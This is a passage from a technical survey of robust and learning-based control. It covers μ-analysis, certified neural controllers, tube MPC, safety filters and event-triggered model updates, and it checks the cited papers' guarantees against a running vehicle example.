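If the engineer knows only the size of the input error, the small-gain condition cannot be loosened, because some error of size 0.8 would keep the loop oscillating forever. But the engineer often knows more. For example, if the motor always delivers a fixed share of the commanded speed, this loop is stable for any positive share, even 300 percent.

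The structured singular value, written μ, makes use of such knowledge. Collect the separate errors in a matrix Δ and let M be the matrix that describes the rest of the loop at one frequency. Then

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the known structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0).

The size of a matrix here is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the determinant is zero, the loop can sustain an oscillation without outside input. The loop is stable for every error that has the known structure and is smaller than 1 divided by the peak of μ over all frequencies.

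A vehicle might have two motors with independent errors δ₁ and δ₂, where an error signal from motor 2 reaches motor 1's command four times as large, and one from motor 1 reaches motor 2's command at a quarter of its size. The small-gain condition uses the largest gain, 4, and allows errors below 0.25. But a signal returns to its starting point only after passing through both motors, which multiplies it by 4 × 0.25 × δ₁δ₂ = δ₁δ₂. The loop is therefore stable as long as both errors are below 1, and μ is 1. The small-gain test is four times too strict because it also covers errors in motor 2 that depend on motor 1's command, which separate motors don't have.

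The exact value of μ is hard to compute when there are many errors, so engineers usually calculate upper and lower bounds. Only the upper bound is safe to use for the tolerance.

### A certified neural controller

The structured singular value applies to linear loops. For a nonlinear system under a neural network controller, engineers can instead look for a storage function, an energy-like quantity that no error in the uncertainty set can increase. If the function starts below a given level, it stays below that level. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a neural controller and a storage function together for a simulated inverted pendulum.

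In the test of model uncertainty, the actual torque can differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 percent of the command. This covers a motor that always delivers a fixed share between 75 and 125 percent of the commanded torque, as well as errors that vary over time. The outcome is the area, in rad · rad/s, of the region of angles and angular velocities that has a stability certificate for every such error.

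| Method | Certified area | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.80 | 0.03 minutes |
| Direct verification before training | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Training the storage function only | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| Training controller and storage function | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

The baseline turns the stability conditions into linear matrix inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. It replaces the known nonlinear functions (gravity and the torque limit) with ranges that contain them, which in effect treats known physics as uncertain. The second method keeps the same controller and storage function but uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to analyse the known functions directly, so only the torque error is still represented by a range. This change in analysis alone raised the area from 0.80 to 6.0.

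Training then added 35 percent to the region. It searches for combinations of state and torque error that violate the stability conditions and adjusts the networks to remove the violations, while rewarding a larger region. Formal verification follows because the search can miss violations. Most of the improvement over the baseline thus came from a less wasteful description of what was already known rather than from the better controller.

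Verification took 96 of the 115 minutes in the last row. Redesigning this controller after every retraining would require a new certificate each time, which is acceptable for occasional changes but far too slow for a model that changes every second. The certificate also covers only the uncertainty that Junnarkar and colleagues included. A wrong friction coefficient, for instance, produces an error even when the commanded torque is zero, so it lies outside their uncertainty set. They did not test the controller on a physical pendulum.

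### Plans with a tube around them

Predictive control accounts directly for limits on positions and inputs. At every time step, the controller uses the model to plan a sequence of inputs that keeps the system within the limits, applies the first one, measures the new state and plans again. If the model is wrong, the system drifts away from the plan and may cross a limit even though the plan stayed within it.

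Tube-based predictive control surrounds the plan with a region, the tube, that contains every trajectory the bounded error could cause. For the vehicle with ε = 0.10 m/s, the design has four steps:

1. Add a feedback correction that pulls the vehicle toward the planned position. Its deviation d from the plan then obeys d' = −k d + Δ, the same equation as the tracking error.
2. Calculate the tube. Starting from a measured position, the deviation after t seconds is at most (ε/k)(1 − exp(−kt)), which is 0.032 m after half a second and never more than 0.05 m.
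3. Tighten the limits. The plan has to stay 0.05 m away from any wall, and it must leave 0.10 m/s of the motor's speed unused because the correction may need it.
4. Require the plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a simple feedback law can keep the vehicle within its limits indefinitely.

Without the correction, the deviation could grow by 0.10 m every second, and a five-second plan would need a margin of half a metre. The terminal set ensures that a planner with a solution now will also have one at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility.

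The bound on the error may depend on the plan itself. Dey and Bhasin treat everything their linear model misses as one disturbance,

w = (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u + d,

where the hats mark estimates and d is the external disturbance. The first two terms grow with the state and the input, so a bound that covers all permitted states is much larger than necessary near the target. Their *Adaptive Tube MPC* therefore calculates which states the system can reach at each step of the plan and bounds w separately for each step.

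The shape of the tube is a set S of deviations that the system can't leave. From any deviation in S, one step of feedback followed by any possible disturbance must lead back into S. For example, if feedback halves the deviation at every step and the disturbance is at most 0.1 in either direction, S is the range from −0.2 to 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2.

Each time new data shrink the uncertainty set, the algorithm recalculates the tube and the terminal set. The tube becomes narrower, and the terminal set becomes larger and so easier to reach. A new model can still leave the planner without a solution. The algorithm then returns to the previous estimates, for which a solution is known to exist, but can still use part of what it has learned about the uncertainty set. In a simulated system with two states, the tube was visibly narrower than that of a fixed robust design after a single time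 step, and the state approached its target faster and at a lower total cost.

### Safety filters with a margin

A safety filter leaves the main controller as it is, checks each input the controller proposes and changes the input only when necessary. This is convenient when the main controller is a neural network that nobody can analyse.

For the vehicle, let v be the correction that the controller proposes, so that e' = v + Δ. A common rule allows the vehicle to approach the edge of its permitted range only at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. With a factor of 2 per second and a model error of at most δ, this means

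−2(0.05 + e) + δ ≤ v ≤ 2(0.05 − e) − δ.

The term δ is the margin for model error. Suppose the vehicle is 0.02 m ahead of its target. If δ = 0.04 m/s, the filter permits any correction up to +0.02 m/s, so the vehicle may move a little further ahead. If δ = 0.10 m/s, the filter leaves the main controller only one option, a correction of exactly −0.04 m/s, which is what the original feedback law −2e prescribes. Above 0.10 m/s, no correction satisfies both inequalities, so the filter has the same error tolerance as the first calculation gave.

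More complicated systems often use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and which must decrease over time. The filter enforces V' ≤ −αV for some rate α. Since V' depends on the model, the filter needs a margin equal to the steepness of V multiplied by the largest model error.

In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) use such a filter, which they call a shield, on simulated robot arms. A classical adaptive controller supplies most of the torque, a policy trained by reinforcement learning adds a correction, and another network estimates the dynamics missing from the physical equations. The Lyapunov function is also learned. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that the arm converges exponentially to its target if the margin covers the true model error.

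They bound the model error empirically and only inside an operating region. The proof requires the largest error in that region, but training gives only an average squared error. They also estimate the steepness of V empirically, and they acknowledge that strong disturbances can push the arm out of the region, where the guarantee no longer applies. Their conservative estimate of the steepness is about 600, so a model error of only 0.01 would require a margin of 6.

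They tested a margin of 0.5 on an arm with two joints, carrying the 0.4 kg payload at the centre of their evaluation:

| Controller | Tracking error, normal friction | Tracking error, fivefold friction |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive controller alone | 0.417 rad | 0.398 rad |
| Learned shield without margin | 0.247 rad | 0.304 rad |
| Learned shield with margin | 0.443 rad | 0.452 rad |

With the margin, the learned controller did worse than the adaptive controller on its own. Cirrincione and Fagiolini conclude that the model error was small enough here that the margin was unnecessary, and suggest adjusting the margin to a calibrated error estimate in future work. But the proof for the version that performed best requires an exact model, so that version's good results are not evidence for the guarantee.

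Results without the margin were also poor for other payloads. With an empty gripper and normal friction, the tracking error was 22.1 rad, compared with 0.5 rad for the adaptive controller, although training had included empty grippers. The paper attributes this to states where V is almost flat. In those states, the filter divides by a number close to zero, so a small violation produces a very large torque. Because the filter itself can cause a failure, its formula needs testing even if the error bound is right.

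A safety filter that plans several steps ahead can also keep the system where the model is reliable. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, combine such a filter with a tube. At each step, the filter searches for the input closest to the proposed one that can start a plan whose tube respects the safety limits and ends in a terminal set. The tube must also stay within a "certain set", where an ensemble of neural networks largely agrees.

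The measure of certainty is the share of the predicted variance that comes from noise in the system rather than from disagreement between the networks. If noise contributes a variance of 0.04 and disagreement 0.01, the share is 0.8. The designer chooses the minimum share that counts as certain. The filter calculates the tube from the noise, plus an allowance for the error of its linear approximation, and treats the model's bias inside the certain set as negligible. This assumption fails if the networks agree on a wrong prediction, as they would after a change in the wind. Frauenknecht and colleagues report far fewer safety violations than with earlier filters based on neural networks, but they benchmarked a simplified version of the method they analyse in theory.

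### The price of a larger uncertainty set

In the vehicle example, a wide uncertainty set reduces performance. With ε = 0.10 m/s, the tube fills the entire 0.05 m limit, so the plan has to follow the target exactly. With ε = 0.04 m/s, the tube takes up only 0.02 m, and the planner can use the other 0.03 m to accelerate more smoothly.

The pendulum study suggests how much tolerating model error can shrink a controller's certified area. When Junnarkar and colleagues assumed a correct torque model and a small external disturbance, the trained controller had a certified area of 12.5, compared with 8.1 under the torque uncertainty. The two tests also certify different properties, so the uncertainty may not explain the whole difference.

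Racing shows the price in seconds. Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPE*, compared controllers on a simulated 1:43 scale car with sensor noise, delays and altered vehicle parameters. Their robust predictive controller keeps the car at least 0.10 m away from the edge of a track whose half-width is 0.23 m. These are the lap times at a moderate noise level, with three learned models of the car:

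| Predictive controller | Enhanced Physics Model | Deep Dynamics Model | Deep Pacejka Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5.92 s | Failed | 6.14 s |
| Adaptive | 5.64 s | 6.10 s | Failed |
| Robust | 6.80 s | 7.08 s | 7.22 s |

With the first model, the robust controller was 15 percent slower than the nominal one and 21 percent slower than the adaptive one, which updates model parameters during the lap. But it was the only one to finish with every model. The comparison doesn't isolate how much the margin slows the car, because the robust controller also estimates and compensates for disturbances, and its margin is a heuristic without a proven tube. Each learned model also serves as the simulated car, so the three columns show results for different cars. Still, the results fit the expected pattern, in which the margin slows every lap and helps only on those where the other controllers fail.

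Retraining can lower the error bound, which permits a smaller margin without necessarily reducing the tolerance. If new data lower the bound on the vehicle's model error from 0.10 to 0.04 m/s and the gain stays at 2, the controller still tolerates an error of 0.10 m/s. The engineer could instead lower the gain to 1, which would make the vehicle less sensitive to measurement noise. The tracking error would still settle within 0.04 m, but the tolerance would fall to 0.05 m/s, so the next retraining would have to start at a smaller error.

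## Triggering on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty

A trigger can fire before any error appears if it monitors the error bound instead of the error. Suppose the vehicle drives onto a stretch of track where it has no measurements. Its error bound in m/s is 0.02 + 0.2 × the distance in metres from its last data point, so the bound reaches the tolerance of 0.10 m/s after 0.4 metres. The vehicle then measures the drift and adds the result to the model, which lowers the bound to 0.02 m/s. This happens every 0.4 metres, so 10 metres of new track require 25 updates.

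One measurement every 0.8 metres was enough when the data lay on both sides of the vehicle, but a vehicle entering new track has data only behind it. On the second pass, every position is within 0.2 metres of a measurement, so the bound never exceeds 0.06 m/s and the trigger doesn't fire.

This fixed threshold keeps the vehicle within 0.05 m of its target. Umlauft and Hirche want the tracking error to shrink to zero, which requires a threshold that tightens as tracking improves.

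### The Lyapunov argument

For the vehicle, the argument uses the function V = e²/2, which is zero on target and positive everywhere else. Since e' = −k e + Δ, where Δ is the model error,

V' = e · e' = −k e² + e Δ ≤ −|e| · (k|e| − |Δ|).

V therefore decreases as long as |Δ| is smaller than k|e|. A vehicle far from its target can cope with a large model error because its feedback correction is strong there, but close to the target even a small model error can stop the progress. With k = 2 per second, the numbers are:

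| Tracking error | Model error that can stop it from shrinking | Distance from the data at which the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.4 m |
| 0.02 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.1 m |
| 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s | 0 m |

For systems of higher order, Umlauft and Hirche replace e with the filtered tracking error r. In a pendulum, r is the velocity error plus a constant λ times the position error. If r is zero, the position error shrinks at the rate λ, so it's enough to drive r to zero. The trigger fires when

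β σ(x) ≥ k |r|,

where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the Gaussian process at the current state and βσ is its error bound. The proof of stability has three steps:

1. With exact measurements, the model passes through every data point. Right after an update, the model error at the current state is zero and V decreases.
2. As the system moves away from the data point, σ grows. Until the trigger fires, βσ is below k|r|. If the bound is valid, the model error is also below k|r|, so V keeps decreasing.
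3. When βσ reaches k|r|, the algorithm adds a data point and the process returns to step 1.

Each update also changes the controller, and switching between controllers can destabilise a system even if each one works on its own. The proof rules this out by using the same V for all models. The tracking error then converges to zero from any starting point with probability at least 1 − δ. Umlauft and Hirche interpret δ as a share of possible systems rather than a failure rate over time. If the bound holds for the system at hand, convergence is certain, and otherwise the guarantee never applies.

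For systems where the designer doesn't know how strongly the input acts, Umlauft and Hirche prove only that a high enough gain keeps the tracking error bounded, but the designer can't calculate how high the gain must be.

The argument requires an accurate model only at the current state, so the algorithm can delete all but the latest data point and still converge. It then has to update more often, particularly when the system returns to states it has already visited. If memory is limited, the algorithm can still keep more than one point, provided that βσ remains below k|r| after each deletion. A predictive controller could not rely on a single point because it plans through states some distance from the current one.

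### Why updates don't pile up

The threshold k|r| shrinks along with the tracking error, so infinitely many updates might occur in a finite time. Control engineers call this Zeno behaviour, and no computer could carry it out.

Umlauft and Hirche rule it out by following the ratio σ/|r|. This ratio is zero after an update and must reach k/β before the next one, and they show that it can only rise at a limited rate. Suppose the vehicle approaches a fixed target with exact measurements, so its bound is 0.2 m/s per metre of distance from the last data point. The trigger fires again when the tracking error has fallen to one eleventh of its value at the last update. That takes at least 0.94 seconds, whether the vehicle started 1 metre or 1 millimetre from the target.

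The proof assumes that σ changes no faster than a constant times the change in r. This is true for a fixed target, but a vehicle following a moving target covers new ground even when its tracking error hardly changes. At 1.5 m/s and a tracking error of 0.01 m, the trigger fires after 0.1 m, or about 0.07 seconds. At 0.001 m, it fires after about 0.007 seconds. Any finite period still contains finitely many updates because the tracking error never quite reaches zero, but the theorem's minimum time between updates does not follow in this case. Umlauft and Hirche impose a lower limit of 0.00001 on r in their simulation to avoid numerical problems, which also stops the threshold from shrinking further.

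### Noisy measurements

If the drift measurements contain noise with standard deviation σₙ, an update no longer brings the model error at the current state to zero. The standard deviation of the Gaussian process there falls below σₙ, but the proof can't rely on it falling much further. It therefore guarantees progress only while k|e| is larger than βσₙ, and the tracking error converges to a ball of radius

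βσₙ/k.

With σₙ = 0.01 m/s, β = 2 and k = 2 per second, the radius is 0.01 m. This is the last row of the table, where the trigger would fire even at a data point. Umlauft and Hirche switch the trigger off inside the ball. Repeated measurements at the same place could average out some of the noise, but the theorem doesn't need them.

This ball fits within the vehicle's limit of 0.05 m. But its radius is proportional to β, and with β = 20 it would be 0.10 m, twice the limit. An overly cautious β can therefore make the guarantee too weak to meet the safety requirement, even if the vehicle tracks well.

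### What the simulation shows

Umlauft and Hirche tested the trigger on a modified pendulum that had to follow a sine wave for 100 seconds. The algorithm stored 51 points with the trigger and 200 with an update every half second. The trigger also reduced computation time for the whole simulation from about 11 seconds to about 5, and memory use from 0.48 to 0.21 megabytes. The condition βσ ≤ k|r| held throughout the event-triggered run, but the periodic run often violated it. The stability proof therefore doesn't cover the periodic run, though the violations don't mean that the pendulum became unstable.

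The fourfold saving depends on the task. The pendulum repeats the same motion, so the trigger stops firing once there are enough data along the path, while the periodic scheme keeps adding points. The saving would have looked much larger over a run of 1,000 seconds, and smaller if the reference trajectory had kept entering new regions.

The simulation also met the theorem's assumptions by construction:

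- The algorithm knew the kernel parameters and did not have to estimate them. In a second simulation, it did estimate them, but there it updated the model on a fixed schedule, so neither simulation tests the trigger with an unknown kernel.
- Umlauft and Hirche did not simulate the pendulum equation itself. They fitted a Gaussian process to it with dense data and used the resulting function as the true system, because this function is sure to have a finite norm for the chosen kernel.
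- They set β to 7 instead of calculating it.

The last choice matters most for the guarantee. The theorem uses

β = √(2B + 300 γ ln³((κ + 1)/δ)),

where B limits the squared norm of the unknown function, κ counts the updates and γ is the most information that the measurements could give about the function. With the simulation's noise and kernel settings, a single measurement already makes γ about 19. After 50 updates and with δ = 0.01, β would be at least 1,800, even if B were zero. Umlauft and Hirche point out that β appears only in a ratio with the gain k, so a designer can compensate for a large β with a higher gain. Here the gain would have to be more than 250 times higher, which runs into their own objection to high-gain control.

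With exact measurements, β only has to equal the function's norm. The test function was a finite sum of kernel functions, so Umlauft and Hirche could have calculated its norm and compared it with 7. The simulation shows that the trigger saves data when the bound behaves well, but it gives little evidence about whether a designer could obtain such a bound for a real pendulum.

### Extensions to backstepping and safety constraints

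*Backstepping Tracking Control Using Gaussian Processes with Event-Triggered Online Learning* (Jiao, Capone and Hirche, 2022) extends the method to systems in which the input acts through a chain of intermediate states. In a robot arm, for example, the voltage changes the motor current, which produces the torque that moves the arm. Backstepping designs a controller for each link of the chain in turn. Each link can have its own unknown part and its own Gaussian process, and the trigger compares the combined error bound with the combined tracking error.

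The trigger is off inside a ball whose radius the designer can also increase by a factor η. For any chosen number of updates, there is an η that makes the algorithm stop collecting data after that many updates. For the vehicle, η = 3 would increase the radius from 0.01 to 0.03 m, still within the 0.05 m limit.

In 100 simulated runs of a one-link arm, the triggered controller collected a median of 296 points. The comparison controller used 400 points from an earlier run, and its median tracking error was more than twice as large (155.8 against 71.2). But those 400 points came from a controller with no learned model, so many probably lay far from the desired path. The comparison shows the value of collecting data where the arm goes, but isolating the trigger's effect would require a comparison with periodic updates during the same task. Jiao and colleagues set β to 2, again without calculating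 it.

*Safe Learning-Based Feedback Linearization Tracking Control for Nonlinear System with Event-Triggered Model Update* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a quadrotor following a path around obstacles in the wind. At each step, an optimiser looks for an input that satisfies a stability condition and a safety condition, both with a margin of β times the standard deviation. If no input satisfies both, the optimiser may violate them at a high penalty. The model update starts when the chosen input violates the stability condition.

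This weakens the warning because the trigger fires after the stability condition has failed rather than just before, and a violation of the safety condition alone doesn't fire it. Wu and colleagues also set β to 1, although about 32 percent of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. In the simulations, the quadrotor hit no obstacles and tracked all five test paths more accurately than two competing methods, but these results aren't evidence for the high-probability guarantee.

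In *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024) use a trigger that monitors whether a safety filter can still find a safe input. This depends on the model's uncertainty about the input's effect. Suppose the model estimates that each 1 m/s of commanded speed moves the vehicle at 0.9 m/s. With an error bound of 0.3, the true effect is between 0.6 and 1.2, so the filter can choose a command that moves the vehicle away from a wall. With an error bound of 0.9, the effect might be zero, and no command is sure to help. The ratio of the estimated effect to its error bound must therefore stay above 1, and the algorithm updates the model as the ratio approaches 1.

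An ordinary data point may not raise this ratio. For example, a measurement taken when the input is zero contains no information about the input's effect. The algorithm therefore increases the input in a safe direction, up to a minimum size that Lederer and colleagues calculate. They criticise earlier triggers for safety constraints because these could require arbitrarily large inputs during an update, which no motor can deliver. Their own guarantee assumes that the unknown functions are random draws from the chosen Gaussian process, so it also depends on the kernel.

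In *Can Learning Deteriorate Control?*, Dai, Lederer and colleagues (2023) object that such triggers assume a computer can evaluate them at any instant. Lederer and colleagues allow for the time between control steps by making the trigger fire early.

*Safety-Critical Randomized Event-Triggered Learning of Gaussian Process* (Zheng, Shi and Shi, 2025) starts from a planned path instead. Its algorithm generates many random trajectories to estimate how far disturbances could push the system, and uses this estimate to design a path that is safe with high probability. It then discards irrelevant data, learns a local model around the path and updates the model when a trigger fires. The model has to be accurate only in a smaller region, but the safety estimate depends on the quality of the random trajectories.

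### When the model is confident but wrong

All these triggers can miss a change in the wind on a stretch of track that the vehicle has already measured, because the new wind doesn't affect the calculated bound. Suppose the drift there rises from 0.3 to 0.7 m/s. The vehicle settles 0.2 m from its target, four times its limit, but the bound is still at most 0.06 m/s, so a trigger with a fixed threshold of 0.10 m/s doesn't fire.

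Umlauft and Hirche's trigger is even less likely to fire. Its threshold, k|e|, has risen to 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 m/s, and the bound reaches that value only 1.9 metres from the nearest data point. A higher threshold makes sense when the bound is valid, since the feedback is stronger farther from the target. But if the bound is wrong, the growing tracking error raises the threshold and makes the trigger less likely to fire when the vehicle needs a new model.

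Even an update might not correct the model. If the Gaussian process holds one old measurement of 0.3 m/s and one new measurement of 0.7 m/s from the same place, with the same small noise, it predicts about 0.5 m/s. The model error is still 0.2 m/s, but the standard deviation has fallen by about 30 percent. Keeping only the latest data point avoids averaging the two. The trigger then fires regularly on both old and new track, and the next update adds the changed wind to the model. However, a vehicle with the fixed threshold needs 25 updates for every 10 metres on every pass.

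A wrong kernel can delay the trigger even if the wind never changes. With the earlier squared exponential kernel, a single exact measurement and β = 2, the bound reaches 0.10 m/s after 0.10 metres if the drift varies over a length scale of 1 metre. If the designer has assumed 3 metres, the trigger doesn't fire until 0.30 metres, where the correct bound is 0.29 m/s. The model error could be almost three times the tolerance before the first update.

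*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) reduces this risk by using the data to find a range of plausible kernel parameters and calculating a bound that covers the whole range. In the paper's experiments, this bound performed significantly better than those of ordinary and fully Bayesian Gaussian processes. The bound can still miss a change in the wind, because the range comes from data recorded before the change.

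The velocity reading that the vehicle takes for an update could expose either mistake. If the model predicts a drift of 0.3 m/s with an error bound of 0.06 m/s, and the vehicle measures 0.7 m/s, that is strong evidence that the bound is wrong. But Umlauft and Hirche's trigger depends only on the standard deviation and the tracking error, so the algorithm adds the reading to its data without comparing it with the prediction.

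## Triggering on observed errors and costs

If the noise in the velocity reading is bounded, a single reading can reveal that the wind has changed, but the vehicle has little time to react. With a model error of 0.4 m/s, a vehicle that starts on target passes its 0.05 m limit after 0.14 seconds, or 14 readings at 100 per second.

The decision is harder if the noise has no fixed limit. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. An alarm set at a measured error of 0.15 m/s would fire about every four seconds even if the model were perfect. At 0.25 m/s, false alarms would come about every five hours, but a true model error of 0.12 m/s, which exceeds the tolerance, would take two seconds on average to set off the alarm, and the vehicle would pass its limit after 0.9 seconds. Combining many readings gives a better compromise between false alarms and delay,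 and most of the triggers below do this.

### A reading that no parameter can explain

An empty parameter set can trigger retraining. In the earlier example, y = θu + noise, the noise is at most 0.1 in magnitude and the data have limited θ to [1.1, 1.3]. A new reading of y = 0.8 at u = 1 requires θ to be between 0.7 and 0.9. No θ lies in both ranges, so the parameter set is empty and retraining is triggered.

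*Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) suggests treating an empty parameter set as a sign of an abrupt change and then restarting the algorithm from the initial set, which in the example is the range from 0.5 to 1.5. The controller then has to tolerate much more uncertainty, and the restart helps only if the new θ lies in that range.

This trigger never gives a false alarm while its assumptions hold, because the measurements never rule out the true θ. However, an alarm does not show which assumption failed. A reading of 0.8 could mean that θ has changed, that the noise exceeded its limit or that the response was never proportional to the input.

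The trigger can miss small changes. If θ falls to 1.05, a reading at u = 1 might be 1.10, which allows [1.0, 1.2] and leaves [1.1, 1.2], a smaller set that excludes the true value. For a model that uses the midpoint of 1.15, the error bound is then 0.05 per unit of input, but the true error is 0.10. The trigger fires only when noise pushes a reading low enough. A larger input speeds up detection. At u = 4, practically every reading would contradict the original set, so excitation helps to detect a change as well as to learn from it.

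*Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) calculates which parameters could have produced a block of recent measurements and uses the result to update the running set of possible parameters. Checking a whole block makes a contradiction more likely, since each measurement can rule out more values.

### The time between messages

Solowjow and Trimpe's triggers for networked systems pool the data by counting messages. Suppose a control centre knows the vehicle's commanded speed and predicts its position from that speed and the learned drift. The vehicle reports its position whenever the prediction is off by 0.1 m. A constant model error of 0.05 m/s leads to a message every 2 seconds, and an error of 0.4 m/s leads to one every 0.25 seconds.

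With random disturbances, the times between messages vary even if the model is right. Solowjow and Trimpe simulate the model many times to find the average time it implies, then compare this with the average of the last n observed times. If no time can exceed τmax, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the two averages should differ. Retraining starts when the difference reaches

κ = τmax · √(ln(2/α) / (2n)),

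plus a small allowance for the finite number of simulations. If the model is right, the probability of a false alarm in one such test is at most α. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many messages.

In their example, the true system keeps 90 percent of its state from one step to the next, but the model assumes 80 percent. Under the model, messages should be 28.6 steps apart on average. With n = 300, α = 0.05 and τmax = 100, κ is about 7.9, so the observed average should lie between about 20.7 and 36.5. The 300th message came at step 4,961, an average of 16.5 steps, so the trigger fired.

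Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution between 0 and τmax, which makes the threshold wide. A second version of the trigger compares the whole distribution of times. For every duration, it compares the observed share of shorter times with the share the model implies, and it fires if the largest difference exceeds κ/τmax. Because κ is proportional to τmax, this version doesn't need a value for τmax. It also caught the model whose two mistakes cancelled in the average. With 10,000 observed and 10,000 simulated times, a difference of about 2 percentage points is enough to fire the trigger.

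Improving a model can increase the number of messages. In another simulation, the sender had to estimate part of the state from noisy sensors, and its model overstated the sensor noise, so the estimates reacted too little to new measurements and stayed close to the predictions. Correcting the model improved the estimates and increased the number of messages. The trigger must therefore respond when the times between messages are too long as well as when they are too short.

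Baumann, Solowjow and colleagues (2019), in *Event-triggered Pulse Control with Model Learning (if Necessary)*, apply the method to a controller that does nothing until the state leaves a permitted range and then resets it with a pulse. A wrong model changes the time between pulses. With 2,000 of these intervals, each at most 1 second long, and a false-alarm probability of 5 percent per test, their threshold is 0.066 seconds. In a simulation, the trigger detected a doubling of a constant disturbance and a later change in both the disturbance and the system's dynamics. However, waiting for 2,000 pulses can take up to 33 minutes.

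### Control cost outside its expected range

Schlüter and colleagues' trigger monitors the control cost and needs much less data. At every time step, it sums the weighted squares of the deviations and inputs over the last N steps. For a linear system with normally distributed noise, the model determines the full probability distribution of this sum, including the dependence between successive steps.

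To calculate the upper threshold, Schlüter and colleagues use the Chernoff bound

P(J ≥ κ) ≤ E[exp(ξJ)] / exp(ξκ) for any ξ > 0,

where J is the cost. They set the right-hand side to η/2 and choose the ξ that gives the smallest κ. The lower threshold follows in the same way, so a correct model produces a cost outside the range with probability at most η.

Suppose the cost is the sum of the squares of 200 independent, normally distributed deviations, each with a mean square of 1. The expected cost is 200. With η = 1 percent, the Chernoff range is about 142 to 272. The exact 99 percent range is 152 to 255, so the bound is only slightly cautious.

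Schlüter and colleagues compared this trigger with one based on Hoeffding's inequality, in a simulated system with five states that changed at random every 10,000 steps:

| | Chernoff trigger | Hoeffding trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Data per test | The last 200 steps | 20 blocks of 60 steps, spread over 2,400 steps |
| Permitted false-alarm probability per test | 1 percent | 25 percent |
| Delay before detecting a change | 50 to 280 steps | 435, 1,838 and 2,480 steps, with one change missed |

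The Hoeffding trigger needs an upper limit on the cost. It also needs approximately independent samples, so it discards the data between the blocks. It was slower even with a permitted false-alarm probability of 25 percent.

In a larger simulation of about four billion steps and nearly 400,000 changes, the Chernoff trigger misfired in less than 0.01 percent of steps. It typically needed about 200 steps to detect a large change, and longer for a small one. These simulations replaced the wrong model with the exact one after each alarm, so they test detection but not learning.

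The guarantee applies to each time step separately, not to the whole period of operation. At 500 steps per second, a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent per step would mean one false alarm every 20 seconds on average. In an experiment with a real rotary pendulum running at this rate, Schlüter and colleagues therefore started learning only if the cost stayed beyond the threshold for more than 10 seconds. This also kept brief jolts from triggering learning.

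The pendulum experiment began with a slightly wrong model. The cost quickly rose above the threshold but briefly dropped back at 7.8 seconds, which restarted the count, so learning began at 17.8 seconds. The new model and controller roughly halved the cost. About six minutes into the run, the researchers attached a weight to the pendulum, and the trigger detected the change at 374 seconds.

Ten seconds is far too long for the vehicle, but it could still use such a trigger to improve efficiency and a faster one to stay within the limit.

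An alarm can trigger a smaller adjustment instead of a full retraining. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) defines a normal range of performance from 35 days of acceptable operation. When performance leaves that range, the algorithm can keep the prediction model and adjust a few extra controller parameters. This was enough when the actual input was one degree Celsius below the requested setpoint. When demand moved far outside the training data, the algorithm fitted a new prediction model and reset the extra parameters to zero.

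### Betting that something has changed

The tests so far limit the probability of a false alarm each time they run, but a system that runs them continuously needs a guarantee for its whole lifetime. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, obtain one by treating the evidence for a change as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1. The gambler bets against the assumption that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

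Each new observation goes through three steps:

1. Calculate a score, such as the actual value minus the model's prediction.
2. Calculate p, the share of all scores so far that are lower than the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the capital by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is 1 for a bet on high scores, −1 for a bet on low scores and 0 for no bet.

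If p is uniform, the average factor is exactly 1, so the game is fair. The capital then has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would have more than the starting capital of 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often someone checks the capital.

Suppose the model begins to underestimate the drift and p is 0.95 for every new score. A gambler who bets everything on high scores multiplies the capital by 1.45 each time and passes 100 after 13 observations. Vovk and colleagues don't know the direction of the change beforehand, so they divide the starting capital equally among the three values of ε and redistribute 1 percent of it at each step. Their strategy would need about 16 observations.

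Collecting 16 readings at 100 per second takes 0.16 seconds, which is slightly too slow for the vehicle. More importantly, successive readings from one trip are not exchangeable, so the guarantee does not hold. The method is better suited to streams of separate cases. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches to avoid irrelevant alarms, but waiting for a batch delays detection.

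They tested the method on the Wine Quality data set, which contains quality scores for 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. They trained models on white wines, then used them to predict the scores of either more white wines or the red ones. With a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the capital began to rise sharply soon after the switch to red wines and reached about 10⁷⁰. When the later wines were also white, it declined.

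They then repeated the test 1,000 times with smaller samples. These are the median numbers of red wines before the capital reached 100:

| Score | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual minus predicted value | 70 | 55 | 156 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its sign | 222 | 88 | 720 |

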